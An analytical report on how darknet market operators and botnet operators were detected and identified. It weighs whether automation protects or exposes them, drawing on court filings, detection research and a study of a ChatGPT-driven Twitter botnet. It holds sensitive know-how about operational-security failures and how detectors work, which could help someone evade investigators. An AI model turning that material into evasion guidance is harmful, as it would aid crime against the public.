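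In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) model how information is shared within a criminal organisation. Sharing more of it helps members cooperate, which matters because they cannot take their disputes to court, but it also makes the organisation more vulnerable to the police. The best structure can be a hierarchy or a set of separate cells, depending on how the police detect crime. In *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni (2026) found that drug trafficking networks with different balances of efficiency and security followed different paths after arrests, and that the results depended on the intensity and timing of enforcement.

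Automation eases the trade-off because a program can pass work along without containing anyone's name, which removes the link through a person's memory. But if the separate parts all report to one server or draw on one account, that may create a new link, and a server's records are more complete than a courier's memory. Efficiency again favors linking the parts, since one shared server is cheaper and easier to run than ten separate ones.

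### When automation lowers total exposure

When the individual risks are small, the slip formula and the leak formula combine into a simple sum. Let n be the number of actions, p the chance that one of them exposes the operation, m the number of people who know about it, q their yearly leak rate and t its length in years. The expected number of exposing events is approximately np + mqt. With the subscript A for the automated version and H for the human one, automation lowers the chance of exposure if

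n_A p_A + m_A q t < n_H p_H + m_H q t

Suppose the human group described at the start, with fifty actions at a 2% risk each, has ten members, each with a 2% chance of leaking per year, and operates for one year. The right-hand side is then 1.0 + 0.2. In the automated version, the single operator contributes 0.02 and each action adds 0.0005. The two sides are equal at about 2,360 actions, compared with 2,000 if we ignore the people. Removing nine people therefore allows 360 more actions, a modest gain next to the effect of the software's lower slip rate. Over five years, removing them would allow 1,800 more.

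The inequality can come out differently for detection and attribution. Suppose that a tenth of the human group's slips reveal a name, but only a hundredth of the software's do, while anyone who talks names the operator. With 5,000 actions in the year, the automated operation has a 92% chance of being detected, compared with about 70% for the human group. Its chance of being attributed is about 4%, compared with 26%. Both sides of the dispute could cite this example, because automation makes the operation easier to detect but harder to attribute.

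Linking campaigns makes the condition much stricter. In the earlier example, the operator runs 100 unconnected campaigns, each with a 2% risk of exposure, and loses two on average. If automation gives them all a common signature, the operator loses all 100 when any one is exposed. The expected loss then stays at two only if the risk per campaign falls to about 0.02%, a hundredth of the original risk.

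The sum assumes that p is fixed, so that the five-thousandth action is no more likely to expose the operation than the first. That assumption holds for accidental slips, but p rises when evidence accumulates across actions. An observer who can link the actions and knows what normal activity looks like will eventually detect the operation from any consistent difference from normal, however rarely the software slips.

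## How darknet market operators were identified

A darknet market is a website for illegal trade that visitors can reach only through anonymising software, usually Tor. Tor relays traffic through a chain of computers around the world, which hides the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) of the site and its visitors from each other. The market's operators, called administrators, rent the servers, maintain the code and settle disputes, while software handles the trade. In the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2019) against three administrators of Wall Street Market, FBI agent Leroy Shelton describes the usual sequence. The site creates a new payment address for each order, holds the buyer's cryptocurrency in escrow, where neither side can spend it, and normally pays the seller once the seller confirms shipment. It keeps a commission of about 2 to 5% and carries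 messages between buyers and sellers, with optional encryption.

These markets had therefore automated most of their daily work long before AI agents existed. AlphaBay, the largest of its time, had a staff of eight to ten. According to a court filing quoted in Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*, its bitcoin addresses handled about four million transactions between May 2015 and February 2017, or around 6,000 a day. Because the markets used so much software and so few people, they are good cases for studying whether the software or the people expose the operators.

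### Silk Road and Silk Road 2.0

Ross Ulbricht ran Silk Road, the first modern darknet market, from 2011 until the FBI arrested him in October 2013. The Register (2013) reported that someone using the name "altoid" advertised the new site on two forums in early 2011. On October 11 of that year, according to the Daily Dot, the same user posted a job advertisement on a bitcoin forum that asked applicants to write to a Gmail address made up of Ulbricht's first and last names.

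Gary Alford, an investigator at the US tax agency, made the connection by searching the web for early mentions of the site. According to a newspaper profile of Alford, as cited in emptywheel's sceptical commentary *The Heroic IRS Agent Story Should Raise More Questions*, he had Ulbricht's name in early June 2013 but took until September to get the prosecutor and the other agencies to listen. By June the advertisement had been public for about 20 months. Ulbricht had also used his own name to ask a programming question about connecting to Tor sites on the website Stack Overflow, then changed the account name to "Frosty". Stack Overflow still had the original name on file and gave it to the FBI under subpoena.

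The FBI located Silk Road's server separately. WIRED's *The Untold Story of Silk Road Part 2* describes FBI agent Chris Tarbell's visit to the data centre in Iceland that housed it. Tarbell later told the court that a badly configured login page had revealed the server's IP address. Ulbricht's lawyers and several independent security researchers replied that the server's settings did not fit his account, and some suspected the government of hiding another method. The judge rejected the challenge to the evidence without resolving this dispute, because Ulbricht had not claimed a privacy interest in the server.

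If Tarbell's account is right, software exposed the server, and any visitor who examined the traffic could have found it. The server was a rented machine in Iceland, so its address led only to a data centre, while the job advertisement contained a man's name.

Silk Road 2.0 opened within weeks of Ulbricht's arrest. The FBI says it had an undercover agent on the new market's staff from the start, the Daily Dot reported. In May 2014 the site's servers in Lithuania went briefly offline while authorities copied them. Prosecutors alleged that the hosting company's records led to an email address in the name of Blake Benthall, a programmer in San Francisco. The FBI arrested him that November.

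The undercover agent is good evidence for the protection argument. Markets hire moderators because disputes need judgement, and every hire gives the police a chance to place an agent on the staff. Using software instead would remove that chance. How the FBI found the servers is less clear, and critics have suggested explanations ranging from an undisclosed illegal search to a weakness in Tor. A 2016 ruling gives some support to the Tor explanation. The judge in the case of Brian Farrell, another staff member, wrote that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had identified Farrell's IP address while studying Tor. The identification didn't depend on a mistake by Farrell, and a program connecting from his house would have been just as exposed.

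### AlphaBay and the welcome message

Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Bangkok, created AlphaBay in 2014. Its forum software sent a welcome email to new users who entered an email address. In December 2014, the email's header, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide, included Cazes's personal Hotmail address, according to the US government's forfeiture complaint against his property, quoted by VICE. The forum's password recovery emails also included the address.

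The complaint dates the discovery to December 2016, two years later. Cazes had used the address elsewhere, along with nicknames and a company name that also appeared in connection with AlphaBay. Investigators used these to identify him, then confirmed his identity by tracing cryptocurrency.

Cazes made the mistake himself, but the forum software repeated it by applying his setting to every message it sent to new members. Had he written to them by hand, he might have used the wrong account once or twice, and one or two strangers would have received his email address. The argument that automation protects operators relies on the same property of software, that it follows instructions without variation.

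AlphaBay also shows that somebody has to notice the trace a shared flaw leaves, which the earlier calculation left out. More actions don't create such a flaw, but they put more copies of the trace into other people's hands. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each recipient has a one in 10,000 chance of reading the header and passing it to the police. The chance that at least one does so is about 1% with 100 recipients and about 86% with 20,000.

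Correcting the email header would have protected Cazes only from people who joined afterwards, because thousands of earlier emails were already in the mailboxes of strangers, some of whom may have been police officers. Those emails could not be recalled, whereas an operator can delete a forum post or at least ask the forum to do so.

The limits of AlphaBay's automation hurt Cazes again when he was arrested in July 2017. Investigators wanted to seize his laptop while it was open, as agents had done with Ulbricht, because encryption would have made a closed one useless to them, so they caused an outage on AlphaBay's server. According to the complaint, as Lawfare quotes it, the Thai police found Cazes logged in as "Admin" and trying to restart the site. The market could process thousands of payments a day without him, but it needed him to repair it, so the police could choose when he would be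 at his keyboard.

### Hansa under police control

Two German men ran Hansa, which was smaller than AlphaBay and had 3,600 sellers at its height. Dutch officers told WIRED in *Operation Bayonet* that the investigation began in 2016 with a tip from a security company. The company had found a development server, a copy of the site for testing new features, that was reachable on the ordinary internet without Tor. The officers declined to name the company, but *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), a policy analysis of the operation, credits Bitdefender.

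The test server led the police to the live server, in the same Dutch data centre, and to two more in Germany. They copied all of them. One of the German servers held years of the founders' chat logs, including both men's full names and one man's home address. The configuration error exposed a server, but the police identified the founders from these logs, which a chat program had stored.

The logs helped the police a second time when the administrators moved the site, soon after the police copied the servers. The officers suspect that the copying had alerted the administrators. In April 2017 the men made a payment from a bitcoin address that appeared in the logs. The police traced it to a payment company with a Dutch office, whose records identified the recipient as a hosting company in Lithuania. *Crypto-market enforcement* reports instead that the arrested administrators supplied the Lithuanian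 location. But Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch police team, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that the team already knew the location when it asked Lithuania for permission to act, which fits WIRED's account.

On June 20, 2017 German police arrested both men at their computers, and Dutch police moved the whole market to servers of their own. The men handed over their account credentials in custody. For the next 27 days the police ran Hansa, and they changed several of its automatic functions:

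- The site had stored passwords only in scrambled form. The police version recorded them in plain text.
- The site encrypted messages for its users. The police version saved each message first, and many contained buyers' home addresses.
- The site removed hidden data, such as the place where a picture was taken, from sellers' photographs. The police version kept a copy of the original. The officers then staged a fault that deleted every photograph, so that sellers had to upload them again, and this gave them the locations of more than 50 dealers.
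- The site gave sellers a backup file for recovering their money. The police replaced it with a spreadsheet that contacted a police server when opened, and 64 sellers opened it.

They also disabled a feature that required more than one party to approve a payment, which allowed them to seize 1,200 bitcoins.

These users had not become careless, but they relied on protections that ran on someone else's computer, and they saw no sign that the police had taken control of those protections. The four human moderators did not notice either. The officers had studied the administrators' old conversations and took turns imitating them, and Gert Ras, the head of the unit, said of the service that "the quality really went up". The case therefore does not show that more staff would have noticed the takeover.

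When AlphaBay disappeared in early July, its users went looking for another market. More than 5,000 a day eventually registered at Hansa, eight times the usual rate, while the police already controlled the site. In the terms of the linking model, Hansa was the component that the users' separate dealings shared, so the police could connect them all.

The police obtained some data on 420,000 users, including at least 10,000 home addresses. By the time the officers spoke to WIRED, they had arrested a dozen of the top sellers and one high-volume buyer, and had made about 50 warning visits. Automation let the police collect data with almost no effort, but each arrest still needed officers, and the dozen sellers arrested were about a third of one per cent of the 3,600 sellers. WIRED notes that parts of this account come only from the Dutch officers.

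### Wall Street Market

The complaint against Wall Street Market's administrators, Tibo Lousee, Jonathan Kalla and Klaus-Martin Frost, is the most informative of these filings because it explains how investigators identified each man separately. The market advertised 5,400 sellers and 1.15 million customers in April 2019.

Investigators began with the market's servers. In April 2018, at the request of the United States, Dutch authorities copied a server that they believed handled the market's cryptocurrency. Shelton does not explain how it was found. Its configuration file listed the IP addresses of the other servers, because the machines had to communicate with one another. Germany's federal police, the BKA, then found the main database, which contained conversations among three administrators and showed that the market paid out its profits monthly in three equal parts. A development server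 in the Netherlands had three administrator accounts with nearly the same nicknames as the administrators in the database. By then, investigators knew a good deal about how many people ran the market and how they worked, but had not identified any of them by name.

Lousee reached the servers through a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces a user's internet address with its own. The VPN connection occasionally dropped, and his session continued from his real address, which belonged to a mobile internet stick registered under what appeared to be a false name. Between February 5 and 7, 2019, the BKA used electronic surveillance to locate the stick at Lousee's home and at the company where he worked as a programmer. The market administrator's username, "coder420", supported the identification, because Lousee had "420" in a username elsewhere, on a bedroom wall and on his car's licence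 plate.

Investigators linked Kalla to the market through the timing of VPN connections. Someone used a second VPN service to reach parts of the market that only administrators could open. An internet connection at Kalla's home, registered to his mother, contacted the same service during roughly the same periods. One match would be weak evidence, because a VPN has many customers at any given hour, but repeated matches are stronger evidence. Shelton describes the match only as rough and gives no count, so readers cannot judge its strength. Kalla confessed after his arrest.

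Records from the Hansa market, which police had held since 2017, led to Frost. Users of these markets identify themselves with a PGP key, a long code that others use to encrypt messages to them. The administrator "TheOne" had the same key as a Hansa user called "dudebuy". Money from the wallet dudebuy had given for refunds paid a marketing company in October 2016, and the payment processor's records listed the buyer as "Martin Frost", with an email address in his full name. Frost had also paid for video game accounts from a second wallet, which later received money from wallets that collected the administrators' commissions.

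Some of this money had passed through a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A US postal inspector's analysis undid the mixing. German police arrested the three men in April 2019, two and a half years after the payments. By then, the administrators had apparently begun to steal their users' deposits.

This market supports the exposure argument better than any of the others. The payout software paid the administrators regularly from identifiable wallets, and a public ledger recorded every bitcoin payment. Frost made a human mistake by keeping one key in two places, but it helped investigators only because two automated systems had stored the key and investigators had copies of both. Shelton points out that people have a practical reason to keep a key, since it lets them continue to read old messages and prove their identity to others. A program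 that had to keep customers from one market to the next would have the same reason.

### Incognito, Archetyp and the records of older markets

Rui-Siang Lin of Taiwan led Incognito Market from January 2022 until March 2024. The US Department of Justice's *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* reports more than 640,000 drug sales on the site, worth over $105 million. The site's internal payment system, the "Incognito Bank", moved money between buyers and sellers and deducted 5%. The FBI began investigating in 2022 with undercover purchases and carried out searches in July 2022 and August 2023.

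Lin used a cryptocurrency wallet registered in his own name to pay for an ordinary internet domain, which hosted a site promoting the market, according to The Record's *Taiwanese national sentenced to 30 years for running darknet Incognito Market*. His account with the registrar listed his phone number, a Taipei address and an email address that included his first name. The FBI also traced at least four transfers of bitcoin from the market, according to FXStreet (2024). The bitcoin went through a swapping service, became Monero, a currency without a public ledger, and arrived in an exchange account that Lin had opened with his Taiwanese driving licence.

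He also behaved like the human operator the protection argument describes. While running the market from St Lucia, he taught the local police a four-day course on cybercrime and cryptocurrency and bragged about it on Facebook. However, he also had to prove his identity to an exchange to turn the market's earnings into usable money, and the exchange kept the proof, so the published evidence does not depend on the boast. The FBI arrested him at a New York airport in May 2024.

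Two months earlier, Lin had closed the market, stolen at least $1 million from the Incognito Bank and threatened to publish his users' histories unless they paid him. Incognito's users found they were as exposed to the man who built their market as Hansa's users had been to whoever captured theirs.

Archetyp was the largest market case of 2025. *Darknet Trading Platform 'Archetyp Market' Shut Down* (Riehle, 2025) reports that the market operated for over five years and served about 3,200 sellers and more than 600,000 users, who traded drugs worth at least €250 million. In June 2025 police arrested its alleged administrator, a 30-year-old German, at his home in Barcelona. Europol, the EU's police agency, credited years of work on the site's technical structure and money flows but did not publish the clue that first pointed to him. The case therefore cannot show whether automation made him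 easier or harder to detect, but it shows that a market of this size could last five years, about twice as long as Silk Road.

Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, targeted sellers and buyers rather than administrators. *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026) reports that police arrested 354 people, 132 of them in the United States. *Operation TorNado Nets 354 Arrests and $234 Million* (2026), from the commentary site Bureaucracy Times, attributes the cases to intelligence from markets that police had seized earlier. If that is right, Hansa was the start of a routine in which each seized market gives investigators a database to compare with the next one, as they did with Frost's key. Sellers who left a market years ago are still in its records.

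### Human lapses and disciplined software

Defenders of the protection argument could argue that human error exposed these operators, and that a carefully run automated system would have had no Hotmail account to leave in a header and no nickname to reuse. The table lists the traces that connected a market to a person.

| Market | Trace that led to a name | What produced it | Age when investigators used it |
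|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | Job advertisement with Ulbricht's email address | A person | About 20 months |
| Silk Road 2.0 | Hosting records with Benthall's email address | A person | Under a year |
| AlphaBay | Cazes's email address in automatic messages | A person's setting, copied by software | Two years |
| Hansa | Chat logs with the founders' names | People's messages, stored by software | Up to several years |
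| Wall Street Market (Lousee) | Real IP address after the VPN dropped | A software failure | Unknown |
| Wall Street Market (Kalla) | Matching connection times | Ordinary use of the network | Unknown |
| Wall Street Market (Frost) | Reused key and payments in his name | A person, with records from two markets | Up to two and a half years |
| Incognito | Domain and exchange accounts in Lin's name | A person | Unknown |

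People had a part in at least six of the eight cases, and in most of these investigators identified the operator from something only a person would have, such as a private email account. The reading is therefore largely correct about attribution. It fits much less well with how investigators found the machines, because Hansa's test server, Wall Street Market's configuration file and (if Tarbell is right) Silk Road's login page were all faults or features of software.

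More automation might not have prevented these lapses. Software already ran the escrow, the payments and most of the messages on these markets. The people who gave themselves away were doing the remaining work, mainly setting up the site, paying for things and looking for help. AlphaBay's forum software repeated Cazes's mistake because it followed its instructions exactly.

AI agents could take over some of the remaining work. Ulbricht's job advertisement and his question on Stack Overflow were both requests for technical help that an operator with a capable coding agent would not have needed. But if the agent ran on a commercial model, the provider would have much more information to give investigators than Stack Overflow had, because it could link a record of someone asking how to build a hidden market to the customer's account and payment details.

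Money is the harder problem, because an illegal market is of little use to its operator unless the profits eventually reach a person. Frost bought games, and Lin wanted funds he could spend. Software can move cryptocurrency between wallets, but at some point a company asks for a driving licence or a delivery address. Lin could have put someone else's name on the account, but he would then have depended on that person's silence, which is the kind of risk that automation was supposed to remove.

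Other traces did not depend on a mistake by the operator. Kalla's connection times would have matched even if a program had been logging in from his mother's address, and the study of Tor that revealed Farrell's address did not rely on any error of his. Lousee's case lies in between, because his software kept going when the VPN dropped, but a well-designed program would have stopped.

The filings probably make human lapses look more common than they were. Prosecutors need to publish only enough to obtain a warrant or a conviction, and Shelton notes that the complaint does not include everything he knows. A misplaced email address is easy to explain to a jury and reveals no technique, whereas investigators have reason to keep technical methods secret. Prosecutors in the AlphaBay case have said only that investigators located its central server through "advanced analysis", and the Dutch officers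 withheld several details of the Hansa operation for the same reason. An operator who avoided every human mistake in the table would still have faced these undisclosed methods.

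## How botnets are detected and how their operators were named

Unlike a darknet market, which runs on a few rented servers, a botnet runs on thousands or millions of other people's machines, so software does nearly all of its work. Defenders can look for the infected machines and the servers that control them (detection and linking) or for the person in charge (attribution). Researchers have mostly studied detection and linking, while court records mostly describe attribution.

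### From infection to task

A device joins a botnet when malware (malicious software) infects it, for example through an email attachment or a network service that its owner left open. Kimwolf, a botnet that broke records for attack traffic in late 2025, infected Android devices that exposed a debugging service meant for developers, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf DDoS Botnet Operator Arrested in Canada Over DDoS-for-Hire Attacks* (2026). Its targets included digital photo frames and web cameras.

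The infected device, or bot, then needs commands from its operator. *BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) describes two ways of delivering them. Some bots keep a connection open to a chat server, where the operator posts a command and all of them receive it at once. Others read a command file on a web server at intervals, in one reported case every five seconds. Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) describes one of these, Storm, in which the operator published command files under particular search keys and each bot repeatedly queried its neighbours for them.

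Finally, the bots carry out the task and often report back. Both papers cite a survey of thousands of chat-controlled botnets, in which about 53% of commands were for scanning, either to find new victims or to carry out a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which overloads a target with traffic from many machines at once. About 14% were for downloading new software. Other botnets mainly send spam.

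Each step leaves traces with a different party. The owner of a scanned network has records of the scan. The infected machine's own network carries its traffic with the command server, and the internet provider handles its requests to look up domain names. Researchers built a detector for each of these vantage points.

### Detecting a scan within a few attempts

Scanning a network means trying many of its addresses to see which ones answer. Early detectors counted the addresses each visitor tried, and one raised an alarm when a visitor tried more than 15 within a set time. These detectors missed slow scans and flagged busy but harmless visitors such as search engine crawlers. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) instead describes a detector based on failed connections. A scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use, so its attempts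 fail much more often than an ordinary visitor's.

Their detector keeps a running likelihood ratio for each outside address. They assumed that 80% of an ordinary visitor's attempts succeed but only 20% of a scanner's. A scanner's attempt is therefore four times as likely to fail (0.8/0.2), so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4. If the user sets a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% in advance, the detector declares a scan when the ratio reaches 0.99/0.01, or 99, and clears the visitor when it falls to 1/99. Three failures in a row raise the ratio only to 64, but a fourth raises it to 256, which is enough to declare a scan. If one attempt succeeds before then, the detector needs six attempts in all, and the average for a scanner is 5.4.

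Jung and colleagues tested this on a day of connection records from each of two research laboratories. Outside machines contacting the laboratories numbered 190,928 at one and 29,528 at the other. The detector caught all 129 scanners that the laboratories' existing system had flagged. It needed about four connection attempts on average, while the existing system flagged a machine only after it had tried 20 addresses. The detector also caught 72 of 83 machines infected with web worms, and the other 11 had tried too few addresses for a decision. It wrongly flagged 33 of the 2,811 visitors classed as harmless at the larger laboratory and none of the 96 at the smaller. Of those 33, 29 were crawlers or proxies, which pass on other people's traffic.

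The false-alarm rate of about 1% is less certain than it looks. Nobody knew for sure which visitors were harmless, so the researchers classified them partly by how often their connections failed. The detector also measures this, and the researchers called their argument "nearly circular".

The method supports the exposure argument in one important respect, because it counts attempts however slowly they are made. A bot that tries one address an hour reaches the threshold after as many attempts as one that tries a thousand a minute. But the machine the method identifies normally belongs to a victim, and its address doesn't show who sent the order.

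Detection also depends on how stable the scanned network is. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, revisited scan detection because machines and services came and went on many networks. Ordinary visitors' connection attempts fail more often on such networks. If only 60% succeeded, a scanner would make about 13 attempts on average before being caught, according to the formula of Jung and colleagues.

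### Grouping machines that behave alike

A scan detector treats each machine separately, whereas BotSniffer looks for machines that act together. Bots that run the same program and receive the same order tend to respond in the same way at about the same time. BotSniffer groups the machines in a network by the outside server they contact, then checks in each time window whether a large share of a group, such as half, has started scanning, sending spam or posting messages. People who happen to use the same server rarely do this at the same time. Each time a group does, a running likelihood ratio rises, as in the scan detector, until the system reports a botnet. A second test compares the wording of the messages.

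BotSniffer detected the botnet in all eight recordings that Gu and colleagues tried. In about 189 days of ordinary chat traffic, it raised 11 false alarms among 6,848 servers, or 0.16%. Some arose because several people in one channel typed rows of @ signs at about the same time. In one botnet recording, it reduced more than 800 scanning alerts to a single report. However, at least four of the eight recordings came from laboratory set-ups with four bots each, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence about botnets outside the laboratory.

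Timing does not always expose automation. In one of these tests, the bots checked for orders at random intervals, and a method that looked for regular timing in each machine missed them. The group analysis, which looked for similar behavior across machines, still found them because they carried out their orders together.

BotSniffer worked only for botnets that used a central server and one of two common protocols. BotMiner removed both restrictions by grouping machines in two ways. One grouping put together machines whose communications looked alike, for example in the number and size of the data packets they exchanged. The other put together machines that did similar suspicious things, such as scanning for the same service or downloading the same program. Machines grouped together both times were probably bots. The second grouping helped because ordinary file-sharing software can communicate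 much like a peer-to-peer botnet, but it does not send spam.

To test BotMiner, Gu and colleagues recorded ten days of traffic at a Georgia Tech college in late 2007 and added traffic from eight botnets, one at a time, to one of those days. The system detected all eight botnets. It found every bot in six of them and missed one bot in each of the other two, which had four and 259 bots. On the days without added botnet traffic, it wrongly flagged between zero and nine machines a day, out of roughly 640 to 880, often because someone had downloaded a program from an unfamiliar website.

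The recordings of the three largest botnets lacked some or all of the attack traffic, so the researchers assumed, partly from separate trials, that BotMiner would have grouped those bots by their activity. The small botnets illustrate the base-rate problem. With four bots in a day's traffic, BotMiner typically reported all four plus two innocent machines, so a third of the machines it reported were innocent, and on a day without a botnet all of them would be.

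BotMiner also needs the network it monitors to contain at least two bots from the same botnet that behave alike. Gu and colleagues considered an operator who gives every bot its own orders through its own channel, and argued that the result would be a set of isolated infections, no longer a botnet. Operators build botnets to coordinate many machines, and that coordination links the machines. This is the most convincing form of the exposure argument, though it assumes that the bots follow a fixed program.

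Encryption removed some of this evidence by hiding the wording of commands. *CoCoSpot*, a later system, works on encrypted traffic because it uses the sequence of message lengths rather than the messages' content. On more than 87,000 connections from over 20 botnets, it recognised more than 88% of command traffic with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. But it learned from connections that researchers had already labelled, so it is best at recognising known botnets, while BotSniffer and BotMiner needed no earlier examples.

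### Looking for names that do not exist

Many bots find their command server by using the domain name system, the internet's directory, to translate a name such as example.com into an address. Defenders who learn the name can block it, so operators began using domain generation algorithms, which compute a new list of names from a changing value such as the date. The operator registers a few of the names, and the bots try one after another until they get a response. One version of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 names a day and tried 500 of them.

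Defenders can run the same algorithm that bots use to generate domain names. By April 2009, they had registered or blocked every domain name that Conficker's first version would generate. But they first had to reverse-engineer the malware to learn the algorithm, which is slow, and an operator can replace the malware within hours.

*From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to detect bots without a copy of the malware. Most of the domain names that bots generate do not exist, so each bot produces a stream of failed lookups. The paper's system, Pleiades, groups the failed names by features such as length and letter frequency, and separately by which machines looked them up. If many similar-looking names come from the same set of machines, those machines are probably running the same algorithm. Pleiades then learns what the names look like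 and searches the successful lookups for the one that led to the command server.

The researchers ran Pleiades for 15 months at a large North American internet provider that served more than two million customer machines a day. It discovered twelve domain-generation algorithms, six of which nobody could match to known malware. On the day of discovery, an average of 32 machines were using each algorithm, and in one case only five were. A provider could pick out those five among two million because their failed domain lookups followed a similar pattern.

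In the same period Pleiades falsely reported five groups of names. The Chrome browser produced one of these groups by looking up three random names every time it started, to test the connection. Software for sharing a wireless connection did something similar. People had to inspect the results to tell such programs from malware.

Pleiades has to classify single names to find the command server, and it did this less consistently. The researchers tested it on generated names that had led to no server. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it recognised practically all the names from two malware families but only 16% and 21% of those from two others. They concluded that an analyst looking for the command server would usually have to check only 1 to 3% of the names that an infected machine had successfully looked up, starting with those Pleiades ranked highest.

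### What later botnets changed

These four detectors date from 2004 to 2012, and operators have since combined the designs that used to defeat them one at a time. The version of the banking malware Zeus that Pleiades detected in September 2011 already passed orders from bot to bot and used generated domain names only as a backup. Today's largest botnets run on household devices whose owners never check logs and whose traffic no campus technician monitors.

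Operators also use the devices differently. Elliott Peterson, an investigator at the US Department of Defense, sets out the case against Kimwolf's alleged operator in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (2026). Besides launching DDoS attacks, the people behind Kimwolf appear to have sold access to infected devices as residential proxies, which make a customer's traffic seem to come from an ordinary home. Someone using one of their accounts on Discord, a chat service, wrote that 28% of the pool, more than 700,000 internet addresses, was in the United States, and joked that nobody could ban the country. Peterson interprets this as a reference to how hard it is to block such addresses without also blocking real households. Even if defenders know exactly which addresses belong to infected devices, they may not be able to do much with that information.

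A botnet's visibility therefore depends heavily on its task. Kimwolf's attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, roughly three times the previous record, and no target could miss them. The same automated network also supplied rented proxies, a business that is much harder to notice. In January 2026 the same Discord account complained that every attack ruined the proxies and talked of removing the attack functions from the code.

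### The accounts that posted a model's refusals

Researchers also use the word "botnet" for a group of social media accounts controlled by software. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) studied one on Twitter that appeared to use ChatGPT to write its text. Its accounts used stolen selfies, followed and replied to one another, and promoted cryptocurrency and three dubious news websites. Yang and Menczer named the botnet fox8 after one of the websites.

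The researchers found the botnet because the model sometimes refused a request and the software posted the refusal. A search for the phrase "as an ai language model" over nearly seven months returned 12,226 posts from 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was weak evidence that an account was a bot, since about three quarters of a sample of 100 accounts belonged to people who were sharing or discussing ChatGPT's output. But the researchers noticed that some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three websites. All 1,140 accounts that did so behaved like parts of one network.

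Among these accounts' recent posts, 1,205 revealed that a model had written them. Of these, 81% were refusals to write something harmful, and 12% were statements that the model could not do what the request required, such as browse Twitter. The operator had not checked the model's output before posting it, and the software repeated this mistake across the whole network, much as AlphaBay's forum software repeated Cazes's email address. Older bots could not have left this kind of evidence, because they ran fixed scripts, which do not produce refusals.

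Without the refusals, the accounts were hard to spot one at a time. Botometer, an established tool that examines over 1,000 features of an account, classed nearly all of them as human. So did GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text. A detector from OpenAI did better in a test on equal numbers of bots and people. Yang and Menczer then applied it to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and it labelled 815 as bots. But when they examined the 250 with the highest scores by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short messages, such as "thank you" or "amen".

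As a group, however, the accounts stood out. Any two of them were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of people interested in AI. The number of fellow bots following each account clustered closely around 14, whereas real users' follower counts vary enormously. BotSniffer had relied on the same kind of evidence 15 years earlier. Such evidence still worked on bots that used language models because a script apparently still decided when each account posted and whom it followed.

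Nobody named the operator of fox8. The three websites shared an internet address and had registration dates within two days of each other, but the registrations hid the owner's identity. OpenAI may have had account and payment details for whoever requested the posts, but the researchers could not see them. The researchers expected later operators to stop publishing refusals, so fox8 is better evidence of what a careless operator's software reveals than of how visible such networks are in general.

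### From Kimwolf's server to a suspect

Kimwolf is the most fully documented recent case in which investigators traced a botnet to a person. CyberScoop describes it as a variant of Aisuru, another record-setting botnet. Peterson, who had investigated Mirai and several of its descendants, traces Kimwolf's code to Mirai. Someone published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum in 2016, and because anyone can now download it, a match shows what a botnet descends from but no longer helps identify who runs it.

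In December 2025, an employee of the hosting company Lumen noticed that known Kimwolf servers were communicating with a machine that Lumen rented out, which was the command server. Under a search warrant, Peterson obtained its contents, including source code and a log of thousands of attacks. Several victims confirmed that the dates and times in the log matched attacks on them. Up to this point, the evidence all came from software and established what the machine did.

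The logs also listed the internet addresses from which administrators had logged in, and Peterson followed these to a name in several steps:

- Two addresses that appeared extensively in the server's login records belonged to a commercial provider, and Peterson believes they were VPN or proxy addresses. Someone had used both, over roughly the same months, to reach two Discord accounts that discussed running Kimwolf.
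- Someone had also opened those Discord accounts from ordinary home connections in Ottawa. On each of three days in September 2025, both accounts were in use from an address that the telephone company had assigned to the home of Jacob Butler, then in his early twenties.
- Another Ottawa address connected the Discord accounts to several Google accounts, one of which had Butler's full name in its email address. Browser cookies showed that the same device had opened all the Google accounts.

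As in Kalla's case, a match through a VPN is weak evidence on its own. Matches on home IP addresses are stronger. The telephone company reassigned those addresses every few days or weeks, so a match within the same period is unlikely to be a coincidence. Peterson does not say how many logins matched in total.

The nickname "Dort" was a second way to identify the operator. The command server had installed its software from a code repository whose public web page listed a member called Dort, and one of the Google addresses contained the same name. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) publicly identified Butler on February 28, 2026 without access to the server by comparing his email addresses, registrations on criminal forums and posts in public chat groups.

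The affidavit also includes claims people made about the botnet. After a security company wrote about Kimwolf's program file, a Discord user claimed credit for naming it. Someone who admitted working with Butler told Peterson that Butler ran the botnet, and a second associate told the Canadian authorities the same. Peterson warns that the first associate may be unreliable because of their own legal position, but notes that they knew facts that were not public. After police searched Butler's home in March, they found videos on one of his devices that, according to the Canadian authorities, he had recorded of himself launching attacks.

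Butler told the journalist Brian Krebs that he had nothing to do with Kimwolf. Canadian police arrested him on May 20, and he was then awaiting extradition to the United States, so the claims against him remain allegations.

### Five earlier operators

In December 2009, security companies and researchers seized the command servers of Mariposa, a large botnet run from Spain. Its main operator normally connected through a VPN, but in his hurry to regain control he connected directly from home, and Spanish police arrested him early in 2010. Defenders had created the emergency that led to his mistake, as they later did with the outage that brought Cazes to his keyboard.

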